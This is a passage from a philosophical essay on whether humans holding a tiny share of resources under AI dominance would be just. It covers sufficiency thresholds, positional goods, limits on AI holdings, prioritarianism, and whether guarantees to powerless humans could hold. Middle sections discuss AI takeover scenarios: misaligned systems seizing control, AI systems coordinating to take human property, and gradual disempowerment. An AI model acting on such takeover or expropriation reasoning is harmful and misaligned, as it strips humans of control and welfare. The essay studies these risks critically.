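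Axelsen and Nielsen illustrate the difference with two imaginary societies whose citizens have equal welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has sufficient opportunities in every central area. In Squandaria, some people have poor health, never learned to think critically, or suffer disrespect, but superb facilities for counting blades of grass exactly make up for the lost welfare. Axelsen and Nielsen judge Succeedia to be better, and they think Squandarians could demand reform as a matter of justice even if it left them with fewer opportunities to count grass. An AI-run paradise with astonishing entertainment and no politics would be like Squandaria, but richer.

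Their threshold is really a set of thresholds, one for each central area. If *cⱼ* is a person's opportunity in area *j* and *tⱼ* is the threshold there, she has enough only if

*cⱼ* ≥ *tⱼ* for every *j*

Suppose each threshold is 50, and someone scores 95 for health, 90 for personal relationships and 5 for political freedom. Her average is 63, but she is under duress because her political freedom is below the threshold, and better health cannot change that.

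Axelsen and Nielsen's account includes political freedom in "enough", but not every kind of power. They limit claims of justice to what any human being could demand as necessary for a successful life. Influence over one's own social environment meets that test, while counting grass and hot-air ballooning do not. Directing the use of a distant galaxy also seems to fail it, since people throughout history have led successful lives without doing so.

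### Control over one's environment

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes power an explicit requirement. Her version of the capability approach measures a life by what a person is able to do and be. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, explain the idea by comparing someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both go without food, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, and she says a society that overrides these liberties gives its members "a merely animal level of satisfaction". She holds that governments must secure a threshold level of each capability for every citizen, though Ratti and Graves note that she leaves the level unclear.

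The tenth item on Nussbaum's list is control over one's environment. Its political half is being able to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. Its material half includes being able to hold property and seek work on an equal basis with others. People whom AI systems kept healthy, safe and amused would still be below her threshold if they had no vote and owned nothing that the systems could not reassign.

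Excluding humans from control of the wider universe is different, because the political half of this capability concerns choices that govern *one's life*. Iceland has about one in 20,000 of the world's people. Icelanders make their own laws, and nobody thinks they lack this capability because they cannot direct the rest of the world. Humans who governed Earth, or 400,000 galaxies, might be in the same position.

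The comparison with Iceland has limits, because no single power controls everything outside the country, and Icelanders can form alliances, emigrate or increase their share of the world's wealth. Humans in this future could do none of these things in a way that changed the division of resources. They would also depend on AI systems to respect the boundary between human affairs and everything else. The use of a galaxy a billion light years away may never affect a human life, but decisions about whether AI systems may build in the solar system, limit human births or move the boundary itself clearly would. If AI systems made those decisions alone, humans would lack control over choices that govern their lives, even if they ran their own towns.

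A more demanding threshold would also require a say over civilisation's course. Almost no individual has ever had much say, so this would have to mean sharing in people's collective influence, which permanent exclusion would end. Axelsen and Nielsen would ask whether a life without that share can succeed, and it is hard to show that it cannot. Elizabeth Anderson's threshold of equal citizenship, which is based on how people stand towards one another, offers another way to justify a demanding standard.

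### Goods whose value depends on relative holdings

Even control over one's own community may depend on what others hold. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in 1976, and philosophers now mostly use Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's definition. *More on Positional Goods* (Brighouse 2004), which introduces their paper, describes these as goods "whose absolute value, to their possessors, depends on those possessors' place in the distribution". A degree, the usual example, helps its holder get a job if few other applicants have one, but helps much less if they all have doctorates, even though she has learned as much in both cases.

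Positional goods complicate the contrast between having enough and having as much as others. Axelsen and Nielsen imagine a society that gives its aristocrats a second vote and leaves everyone else with one. If the two groups are the same size, the commoners' share of the votes falls from a half to a third, although no commoner has lost a vote. The society is also publicly telling commoners that they are inferior decision-makers. Axelsen and Nielsen conclude that the commoners no longer have enough political influence or respect. They allow that a justification based on superior knowledge might soften the insult, but think the policy would still be demeaning. The same justification might well be available for AI systems, and it might be true.

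The effect is much larger when one group's holdings grow faster than the other's. Suppose that humans and AI systems start out equal and that both become richer:

| | Start | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human holdings | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 times |
| AI holdings | 100 | 999,900,000 | about 10 million times |
| Human share | 50% | 0.01% | |

Humans now have the resources for a thousand times as much food, housing and medicine. But suppose both sides want the same star system for incompatible purposes, and each side's chance of getting it equals its share of their total spending on the contest. If each spends a tenth of its holdings, the humans' chance has fallen from one in two to one in 10,000. Their bargaining strength would fall similarly if it depended on how much they could offer or withhold.

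Security depends less strictly on humans' share of resources, because defence can take fewer resources than attack. If humans needed only a thousandth of an attacker's resources to hold it off, they would have been safe at the start, but later they would have only about a tenth of what they needed. An absolute floor doesn't prevent this, because a guarantee of 100,000 units, or of a million, provides less protection and influence each time AI holdings double.

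Brighouse and Swift infer that growth cannot be relied on to help people who have less of a positional good. Christopher Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, argues that such goods do not give a robust reason to take from the better off. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, explains that this is because people mostly want education as a means to employment, and unequal education might lead to new industries and better jobs even for those who have less of it. Similarly, humans who lose every contest for a star system may not mind much if there are plenty of other star systems.

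Cass separates goods like education, whose value is affected by a person's position relative to others, from goods that consist in having a certain position. First place in a race is the second kind, because no amount of growth can create more first places. Influence over a common decision is similar, since people's shares of it always add up to 100%. Growth can compensate humans for losing influence if they need it only to obtain other things, but not if they need the influence itself.

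Institutions can still weaken the link between wealth and influence. Cass mentions the philosopher Debra Satz's observation that an elite education matters less in Sweden because people can rise to high political office through the labour movement. A constitution could likewise give humans a fixed proportion of the votes on questions that affect them. Humans could then keep their share of power even as their share of resources shrank, provided the owners of nearly everything continued to obey the constitution.

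### Whether the threshold stays fixed

Adam Smith observed that a labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Cass uses the example to show how the cost of taking part in social life rises as a society becomes richer, even though the capability required, to appear in public without shame, stays the same. In a society of enhanced minds, following a public debate might require an expensive addition to one's brain, and humans who could not afford it would fall below the threshold even though it had not changed.

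Enhancement does not always have this effect. Axelsen and Nielsen say that a person is not under duress merely because someone else has more perfectly enhanced health, or better housing. Such differences concern them when they lead to inequalities in status, respect or political influence. By that standard, humans are not deprived of anything just because an AI system never falls ill, but they might be if AI systems made human judgement irrelevant to every decision.

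Another difficulty arises if people's own needs have no ceiling. Axelsen and Shields (2025), in *How Thresholds Matter*, argue that health and security are not satiable, because more resources can always extend a person's life or protect her from another risk. They find it more promising to say that *justice* is satiable, so that others owe a healthy person only what she needs to flourish, even if she could be healthier. This also fits the principle that people can have a duty only to do what is possible, since nobody could provide unlimited health.

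But how much a person needs to flourish may depend on what she has become. A threshold based on an ordinary human life is a natural choice for someone who expects to live for eighty years. Someone who can live for as long as her energy lasts would live 10,000 times as long under allocation A as under allocation C, if she used energy at the same rate. Nesov similarly notes that a small endowment limits how far a human mind can grow. If a person who has enlarged her mind a millionfold needs more to flourish, and can then enlarge it again, she may never have enough. If the threshold stays at the level of an ordinary human life, she passed it long ago, and others owe her nothing for further growth.

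Descendants are the simplest example of the problem. Suppose each person needs 10 megawatts, as in the earlier threshold calculation, and a population of eight billion grows by 1% a year.

| Human share | People it can support | Time until growth uses it up |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 17 billion | about 80 years |
| Allocation C (400,000 galaxies) | 10³⁶ | about 6,100 years |
| Allocation A (4 billion galaxies) | 10⁴⁰ | about 7,000 years |

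These times leave out travel. A population could not cross the Milky Way in 7,000 years, so growth would have to slow long before then. Even without that constraint, having the whole endowment instead of 0.01% would postpone the limit by only about 900 years. No share can support a population that keeps growing exponentially, so any threshold that can be guaranteed has to assume some limit on population. The difference between Earth's sunlight and allocation C is more serious, because people confined to the sunlight would have to limit births within a lifetime and could reasonably ask why AI systems needed everything else.

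The threshold might also have to move because circumstances have changed. Axelsen and Shields consider the view that philosophers should define "justice" so that it is useful for criticising the present world, where many people have too little. On that view, it makes sense to dismiss the complaints of the rich without weighing them, because those complaints distract from more serious ones. Like Vandamme's practical reasons, this reason no longer applies once no human has too little.

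### Limits on what AI systems may hold

If enough power for humans depends on how much AI systems have, one option is to limit how much they have. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns introduced limitarianism, the view that it is wrong to have too much. She argues that money beyond what a flourishing life requires has no moral weight, so its owner has no good objection to giving it up for something important.

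Hickey combines such a ceiling with a sufficiency threshold, or floor. People are entitled to enough to reach the floor. Between the floor and the ceiling, they may keep what they have but cannot demand more, and they must give up anything above the ceiling. For some goods, the two levels can coincide. One vote is not enough if others have ten, so the floor and the ceiling for votes are both one. Similarly, if humans need at least a fraction *f* of the say in a joint decision, AI systems can have at most 1 − *f*.

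Hickey describes two main arguments for limitarianism. The first is that the surplus of the very rich could meet other people's urgent needs. Human needs give this argument little force here, because the scenario stipulates that all humans live well. The second is that extreme wealth buys political power and leaves other citizens with too little of it. This argument applies to AI systems with 99.99% of all resources unless institutions actually separate their wealth from political power.

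A limit would be hard to apply to AI systems, however. Robeyns ties the limit to flourishing, and super-beneficiaries might flourish more with every galaxy they received, so they might have no surplus. If AI systems feel nothing, none of their holdings contribute to their flourishing, and everything they have is surplus. A limit on each holder would also be easy to evade, because four billion copies of the same system could own almost every galaxy within reach even if each copy could own only one. The limit would have to cover AI systems collectively, or at least those that act together.

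Hickey also relies on John Rawls's account, taken from David Hume, of the circumstances in which principles of justice apply. These include moderate scarcity and parties of roughly similar power. The endowment is finite, so scarcity will remain at a large enough scale. But humans would have far less power than AI systems, and on a strict reading they would therefore lose their claims of justice. Nussbaum rejects the requirement of similar power in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), partly because it excludes people with severe disabilities. Anyone who wants to limit AI holdings for the sake of humans has reason to reject it too.

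### What the choice of threshold does to the argument

The trade-off between premises 1 and 2 applies to power as well. If "enough" means subsistence or contentment, humans could have enough while AI systems made every important decision for them. If it includes a say over civilisation's course, premise 1 is false by definition, because humans have no such say in the scenario. But a critic who defines "enough" this way assumes the objection without arguing for it, so a defender can fairly ask why people who live well need that say.

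Axelsen and Nielsen anticipate a similar complaint, that their own view is "merely an egalitarian wolf in sufficientarian sheep's clothing". They reply that equality matters only in some areas, where having less than others leaves people with too little. This distinction is principled, but it turns most of the dispute about power into a dispute about which areas are central.

A single high threshold has another problem. Davies uses a lifeboat case to point out that counting how many people reach the threshold gives no reason to help those who will stay below it whatever happens. If the threshold required a say over civilisation that humans could never regain, the count would be the same whether they were comfortable or miserable. Having several thresholds avoids this. *Defending Sufficientarianism* (2017) revises freedom from duress by setting one threshold for basic needs and another for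 people's fundamental interests as social beings, so that one can take priority over the other. Humans in this future could then have enough to meet their basic needs but too little political power, and meeting those needs would still be worthwhile.

The most defensible threshold for premise 1 seems to require more than contentment but less than a say over everything. Humans would need effective control over the choices that govern their lives, and some part in deciding which matters count as human affairs. If they governed themselves on terms that AI systems could not change on their own, they would meet this threshold with 0.01% of the endowment, and perhaps with less. They would not meet it if they lived by an AI system's permission, even if they were just as comfortable.

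## What a guarantee is worth to people without power

Premise 1 of the three-premise argument is that every human has enough and always will. The scenario assumes the "always will" part, but anyone deciding whether to accept such a future would need a reason to believe it. If humans live well only because AI systems allow it, that reason must come from the character of those systems or from the pressures on them.

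### Four things a guarantee could be

People use the word "guarantee" for several different things, which fail in different ways. A retired teacher may count on her pension because an economist predicted that her old employer would keep paying it, because the employer promised to pay, because a court can force it to, or because its managers are so honest that they would never think of stopping.

The prediction fails if the conditions behind it change, and nobody will have broken an obligation to her. If the employer breaks its promise, she has a grievance but no money, and a company that buys the employer may deny that the promise binds it. Her legal right fails if the court loses the power or the will to act, or if someone changes the law. The managers' honesty can protect her without a court, but she may have misjudged them, they may change, or less scrupulous competitors may put them out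 of business.

Nesov predicts that superintelligences would be generous about humans' quality of life. AI systems could also promise this, but later systems might not consider themselves bound by the promise. A legal right would need an enforcer at least as strong as the AI systems that might violate it. In this scenario, only other AI systems could be that strong, so the security of humans' rights would depend on those systems' reasons for upholding them.

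If AI systems had a fixed disposition to keep humans well off, the guarantee would not need an enforcer. This could fail if training instilled a slightly different disposition, if the disposition changed as systems copied and redesigned themselves, or if systems without it outcompeted those that had it.

### How being useful has protected people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they could not run without human participation. They say this could end even if AI systems never plot against humans or disobey them.

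People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she has money to spend because someone needs her work too. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output.

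States have needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. They also need consent, because no government can force everyone to obey every law. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states" as a contrast. These states live on oil or similar revenue, so they depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

AI could remove the need for people in all these roles. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them, and a country with human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. Once AI systems do most of the work, a government can fund itself by taxing AI profits and keep order with machines. Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies then put little pressure on it. People may still vote, but for politicians who rely on AI systems to draft and explain the laws.

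Culture changes in a similar way. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out too. Ideas that AI systems passed among themselves would not have this limit.

These losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby for favourable laws and sway public opinion, which makes them richer still. Attempts to repair one system can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people depend for their living on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

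Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Only relative disempowerment fits the scenario, so the guarantee has to keep it from becoming absolute.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He thinks democracy spread because countries that educated their people and gave them political power had stronger armies and more productive economies. Citizens who were no longer needed would live on a basic income, compete for shares of it and have plenty of time to protest. Governments would then have a reason to restrict their freedom and little to lose by it.

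Duvenaud expects the danger to come late. At first, goods and services would become cheaper and better, and people might live comfortably for a long time while the machine economy grew. Eventually some basic resource, such as land or energy, would become scarce again. A family living on an acre of land might then seem "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of digital minds.

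Duvenaud compares humans to kings who became figureheads and to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. These analogies fit a loss of power better than a loss of welfare. The British royal family still lives in palaces, but revolutionaries shot the Russian royal family within a year and a half of the tsar's abdication. A former ruler's comfort therefore depends on who holds power next. He concedes that humans might keep "some small rent forever".

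The historical evidence better explains how people gained power than how quickly they would lose it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one after oil made it rich. Pensioners keep their votes although few employers need them. But pensioners have children who work, and today's workers, soldiers and police expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI systems doing those jobs would not expect to become human. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the paper's conclusion but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He puts more weight on people's ability to stop working or rebel, which they would also lose.

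### Living off property

Retired people often live well without being useful to anyone, because they own things. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson (2009) compares a future with vastly more capable robots to a country one might retire to. A retiree needs her neighbours to respect her property much more than she needs them to share her values. If robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, human savings could buy "a comfortable if not central place". Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, adds that taxes on AI and a basic income also depend on existing law surviving, so AI systems need a stake in it.

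Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems such a stake. They model humans and AI systems as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does best by disempowering or destroying it, although the conflict harms both. To prevent this, they would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits. But Guive Assadi (2026) writes in *The case for AI property rights* that their proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour. In the scenario, AI systems may have no use for that labour.

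Assadi's own argument is meant to work even when humans only collect income from what they own. He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, when they could change the constitution and would win a war. He thinks the main reason is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, and people would stop working and investing. Likewise, an AI system that helped to rob humans might have its own property taken next. In a 2026 AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he argues that AI systems brought into the existing property system would come to rely on it.

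A small human share makes this deterrent stronger. Suppose that humans hold 0.01% of all resources and that a general breakdown of property would cost AI systems half of theirs. Seizing the human share gains them 0.01%. A one in 5,000 chance of causing the breakdown has an expected cost of about the same amount:

0.5 × 1/5,000 = 0.01%

Any greater chance makes the theft a bad bet.

However, the chance might be much smaller, or zero. Assadi acknowledges that his argument fails if the AI systems can agree on a different rule that gains them more than they lose by it. The rule might give property only to a single superintelligence, only to those with superhuman ability to coordinate, or only to AI systems. He thinks a single dominant system is unlikely, and in January 2026 he put the chance of a rapid, software-driven explosion in AI capability at 5–10%. He also expects AI systems to keep having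 trouble coordinating, since they may hide information from one another or be unable to commit to future actions.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the third rule. Nobody thinks a farmer who takes eggs from a hen is likely to steal from his neighbours. AI systems could similarly take from humans and still trust one another, especially if they could inspect each other's minds. The supplement also describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The humans there would predictably take over, though nobody can say when.

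Assadi's examples suggest that weaker parties are safer when they share institutions with stronger ones. A lone ice cream seller is safe from Amazon, which is far better organised, because they share a legal system. In Tasmania, settlers shared no institutions with the native population and took everything. Assadi infers that humans would be safer if AI systems joined the economy gradually than if a separate and much more powerful AI society suddenly confronted them. But a gradual start does not ensure that humans and AI systems remain part of the same economy. Once AI systems hold 99.99% of resources, they may trade almost entirely with one another and have little reason to keep humans within the same rules.

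The deterrent also depends on AI systems having interests of their own. According to *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, whoever enforces property rights can also redefine them, and a state with obedient AI workers could seize every company without losing any output, because the workers would carry on as before. Assadi's reply therefore fits a world where AI systems own property and would stop investing if they felt it was insecure. If they simply obey, human owners need protection from whoever gives the orders.

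In *On Owning Galaxies*, Lermen (2026) likewise thinks that property rights always rest on power, and adds that a superintelligence could get people to sign their property away legally. Scott Alexander replied that AI systems might instead follow their developers' published instructions, including instructions to obey the law. Today's economy could then develop into the future one without anyone abolishing money. This is a plausible path to secure property, but that security would depend on the AI systems' disposition to follow the law.

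Even secure ownership might not keep people well off. Wiblin suggests that the cost of space and energy might grow faster than some people's incomes. If a family's income rises by 2% a year and land and energy prices rise by 3%, the amount of land and energy the family can buy halves about every 71 years. People who own the land and energy themselves avoid this problem, unless they are taxed based on the price AI systems would pay.

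### Taxing and regulating AI-run firms

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a legal form for firms that humans own and AI systems run. The firm could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate identifying the firm. If the firm caused harm, a court could take away money and computing power that its AI managers needed for their goals, so even managers that didn't care about the law would have a reason to obey it.

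Arbel and colleagues also use this to answer the worry about gradual disempowerment. They argue that governments could tax the firms to fund a basic income, and that voters could ban AI from critical sectors or let firms grow only if they had a good record. Since automation will make someone rich anyway, they think critics should compare the proposal with the likely alternative, in which a few AI companies keep most of the gains.

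This is a good case for making AI-run firms taxable while human institutions still work. But it works as a guarantee only if voters stay in charge, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Mowshowitz lists practical difficulties: AI systems could hire people to act as nominal owners, countries could compete by relaxing their rules, and human supervisors would mostly approve decisions they did not understand. In the scenario, AI systems also already control the police and the courts, so the law could bind an AI-run firm only if other AI systems enforced it.

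Checks and balances among the powerful might protect people without power. In a response to Kulveit and colleagues that Mowshowitz quotes, the economist Tyler Cowen expects "checks and balances forever". He notes that a lone individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against her, but societies rarely unite in this way. Mowshowitz answers that checks and balances among humans do not protect monkeys. A balance of power protects humans only if some of the powerful have a reason to side with them. Otherwise, rival AI systems might stop any one of them from seizing everything and still agree to let humans lose their share, or be indifferent to the loss.

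### The low cost of keeping humans well

One such reason might be very slight benevolence, because keeping humans alive would take so little. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. With that delay, they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. AI systems might accept this loss because they cared a little about humans, or because someone they traded with did.

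Greenblatt thinks that if misaligned AI systems took over, there is about an 85% chance they would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Together, these estimates give a roughly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the systems would have such a motivation and that it would be enough. Once he includes other causes of death, such as violence during the takeover, he still expects about half of all living people to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at 25%. These are rough guesses, and one reader put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

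A small motivation to spare humans could fail in several ways. An impatient system might care a great deal about a month's delay that sparing them would cause. AI systems in an industrial race might each fall behind if they spared humans, and might be unable to agree on a truce. Or they might never get round to acting on the motivation, as large organisations often neglect goals that require few resources but are unrelated to their main work.

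AI systems might also keep humans alive without giving them good lives. Greenblatt notes that a system with very little concern for humans might boil the oceans and house people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software for perhaps a trillionth of its resources. He thinks preserving Earth would probably also use less than a billionth. But it would use more than the shelter, so to choose it a system would have to care how people live, not only whether they survive.

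Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77 makes the more basic point that being able to give something up easily is not a motive to give it. In Duvenaud's example of an acre of land, an AI system that cared equally about all welfare might take the acre out of benevolence, because super-beneficiaries would get more welfare from it. Humans would therefore be safer with AI systems that cared slightly about humans in particular than with systems that cared a great deal about welfare in general.

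### How small the risk has to become

Each of these replies gives some reason to expect that humans would stay well off for a while. A permanent guarantee needs much more. If the chance of failure is *p* each year, the chance that the guarantee lasts *n* years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A guarantee with a one in 10,000 risk of failing each year has about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 37% chance of lasting 10,000. Its chance of lasting a million years is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. For a 90% chance of lasting a trillion years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in ten trillion.

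No constant risk above zero allows a guarantee to last forever, so the risk has to keep falling, and fast enough. If *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on are the risks in successive years, all below 100%, the guarantee has some chance of lasting forever only if

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite.

The table compares three cases in which the risk starts at 0.01%. In the second, the risk stays constant for 1,000 years and then falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so it is half its starting level in year 2,000 and a tenth in year 10,000.

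| Yearly risk | Lasts 1,000 years | 10,000 years | A million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% | 37% | practically 0% | 0% |
| Inversely proportional to time after year 1,000 | 90% | 72% | 45% | 0% |
| Halves every 1,000 years | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

In the second case, the yearly risk is only one in ten million by the millionth year, but the risks still add up to infinity, so the guarantee eventually fails. In the third case, they add up to about 0.144, which leaves an 87% chance that the guarantee never fails.

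A balance of power among AI systems probably resembles the first case, because new factions and conflicts can arise in any century. A fixed disposition could come closer to the third if AI systems checked every copy of it for errors. It might also carry no yearly risk once the systems had it, in which case the doubt would be whether they had it in the first place.

That kind of doubt, by contrast, shrinks the longer the disposition holds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the disposition is fixed and a 50% chance that it has a 0.01% chance of failing each year. The chance that humans are still well off after a million years is then about 50%. People who had lived well for 10,000 years could be 73% confident that the disposition was fixed, and after 100,000 years they could be over 99.99% confident. The generation that handed over control would have none of this evidence.

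The calculations so far treat failure as final, which is reasonable for people without power, but people with some power can often recover. Suppose the yearly chance of losing a good life is again 0.01%, but people who have lost it have a 1% chance each year of winning it back. In the long run, they live well about 99% of the time. If they can never win it back, that share falls towards zero. The ability to recover from a failure can therefore be worth more than making failure even less likely. Power would not help after extinction, however, and people without power might still recover if a friendly AI system restored what another had taken.

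### Objections that a perfect guarantee would leave

If the risk is zero and everyone knows it, theft, rising prices and the loss of economic usefulness no longer threaten anyone's welfare. A critic who still cites them is disputing whether the guarantee is possible, and has not shown that the future it describes would be bad.

Other objections do not depend on risk. Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humans could no longer direct resources towards ends they chose. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* includes the complaint that even perfectly aligned machines would be masters whom people could not resist.

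Duvenaud wants humans to decide what happens in the rest of the universe. He thinks this hardly differs from wanting them to live well, because a future they would endorse is unlikely to arise by accident once they lose control. Wiblin is less sure, because a universe outside human control might still turn out well if some things are valuable whatever people think of them, or if AI systems have preferences that matter morally.

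A guarantee also sets only a minimum. People certain never to fall below it could still ask why all the remaining resources should go to AI systems that are already better off.

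## Giving priority to the worse off

Humans who already have enough might still claim a larger share, on the grounds that a benefit to them would matter more than the same benefit to a better-off AI system. This prioritarian argument does not depend on where the threshold for having enough lies, or on the gap between humans and AI systems being bad in itself.

### Parfit's Priority View

The best-known statement of prioritarianism comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture he gave in 1991. He starts with a case from Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit represents the children's welfare like this:

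| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian chooses the suburb because total well-being is higher there. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, and he calls choosing the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit finds two ideas in Nagel's reasoning. One is that it is bad that one child is worse off than the other. The other, which Parfit calls the Priority View, is that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. To tell them apart, he asks whether helping the disabled child would be just as urgent if that child had no sibling. Anyone who answers yes is appealing to the Priority View.

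Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude. Climbers near a summit struggle to breathe because of the altitude, and would struggle just as much if nobody were below them. Similarly, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because of her absolute level of welfare, whether or not anyone else is better off. A human's claim to another galaxy therefore depends on how well her own life is going and how much the galaxy would improve it. The AI systems' level of welfare affects only how much their own gains and losses count.

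Parfit's numbers measure welfare, not resources. Resources usually add less to the welfare of people who already have a lot of them, which gives even utilitarians a reason to share them out. But this pattern fails for super-beneficiaries, who may gain more from a galaxy than a human would. The Priority View adds the moral claim that each unit of *welfare* matters less the better off its recipient is, with no exception for super-beneficiaries.

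The view also applies to people who have no contact with each other. Parfit imagines a world whose two halves don't know about each other because nobody has crossed the Atlantic. Half the people could be at 100 and half at 200, or everyone could be at 145. A prioritarian can favour the second option even though the inequality in the first harms nobody's relationships or self-respect. A prioritarian can also be as unconcerned as Casal about inequality between distant galaxies and still give a benefit to whichever galaxy has the worse-off inhabitants.

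### Levelling down

Crisp's argument against equality is a version of what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. In Parfit's example, anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would have to accept that blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, although no blind person would gain anything. They would likewise have to see something good in a disaster that lowered AI systems from 100 to the humans' level of 90. Prioritarians avoid the objection because they see only a loss in such cases.

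Some egalitarians reply that they too think levelling down makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, answers that a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts count in an outcome's favour, though he says the levelling down objection has considerable force but is not decisive. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, think levelling down is good in one respect, which Parfit finds implausible. Their reason is that it ends the unfairness of some people being worse off than others through no fault of their own.

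Egalitarians can also avoid the objection by holding that an inequality is unjust because someone wrongly produced or maintained it. On this view, which Parfit calls deontic, a disaster that hurts the better off does not correct any injustice. A deontic egalitarian could condemn AI systems that seized the cosmic endowment, but might not object if they reached most of it before anyone else.

Parfit doubts that if manna falls from the sky onto a person's land, this alone makes it hers. Nobody made the galaxies either, so AI systems would need more than an early arrival to justify keeping them. But Parfit points out that this only removes an objection to redistribution, without providing a reason for it. The Priority View provides a reason if humans are worse off than AI systems and would benefit from a larger share.

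According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), any prioritarian ranking of outcomes for a fixed population is the same as a ranking by total welfare minus some measure of inequality. An egalitarian who used that measure would therefore rank every division of the galaxies as the prioritarian does, and disagree only about the reasons.

Other egalitarians would reach different verdicts. Larry Temkin imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet that needs it. In one version, the planet's inhabitants are much better off than everyone else in the universe, and in the other they are much worse off, though their welfare is the same in both. Temkin thinks the travellers should sacrifice more in the second version. Prioritarians say the benefit is worth the same either way. They can explain the feeling that the two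 versions differ as regret that, in the first, the asteroid cannot go to people who need it more.

### The formula

Prioritarians usually rank outcomes by transforming each individual's welfare and adding up the results:

*V* = *f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + … + *f*(*w*ₙ)

The function *f* has to be increasing, so that every benefit counts for something, and strictly concave, so that each extra unit of welfare adds less than the one before. A convenient choice for positive levels of welfare is

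*f*(*w*) = *w*¹⁻ᵍ / (1 − *g*)

with the logarithm of *w* taking its place when *g* = 1. A higher *g* means more priority for the worse off, and *g* = 0 gives the utilitarian total. A small benefit to one person counts 2ᵍ times as much as the same benefit to someone twice as well off. That is twice as much when *g* = 1 and eight times as much when *g* = 3.

Parfit leaves the right amount of priority to judgement. In Nagel's case, the formula favours the city only if *g* is above about 1.9. Economists used functions of this shape before Parfit's lecture. Otsuka and Voorhoeve trace them to Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson, who applied them to income around 1970, and to Amartya Sen, who proposed applying them to welfare instead. Economists usually choose values of *g* between about 0.5 and 3.

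Any *g* above zero contradicts premise 2 of the three-premise argument. Suppose the threshold is 80, an AI system is at 100 and a human is at 90. Moving five units of welfare from the AI system to the human leaves both at 95. The total is the same and both have enough either way, so someone who accepts the negative thesis has no distributive reason to prefer either outcome. A prioritarian thinks the outcome after the transfer is better.

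Premise 2 is about complaints, whereas the formula ranks outcomes. The philosopher Matthew Adler connects the two by saying that each person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for her, and that her claim is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she is. On this account, a human at 90 does have a claim to more, though other people's claims may outweigh it.

### A transfer from AI systems to humans

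To see how much a human claim might weigh, suppose that ten billion humans hold a share *s* of all resources, and that each has welfare

*w* = 100*s* / (*s* + *k*)

This curve rises steeply and then levels off towards 100. If a share of 0.01% gives humans a welfare of 90, *k* must be about 0.0000111. A share of 1% then gives them

100 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0000111) ≈ 99.9

so a share 100 times as large makes each human better off by 9.9 units. To provide it, the AI systems have to go from 99.99% of all resources to 99%.

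If the AI systems are not conscious and have no welfare, they are not counted in the sum. The transfer then helps humans and harms no one, so it is right whatever the value of *g*. The same is true of every further transfer, so humans should get everything, as in allocation A, even though raising their share from 1% to 100% would add only about 0.1 units to each human life.

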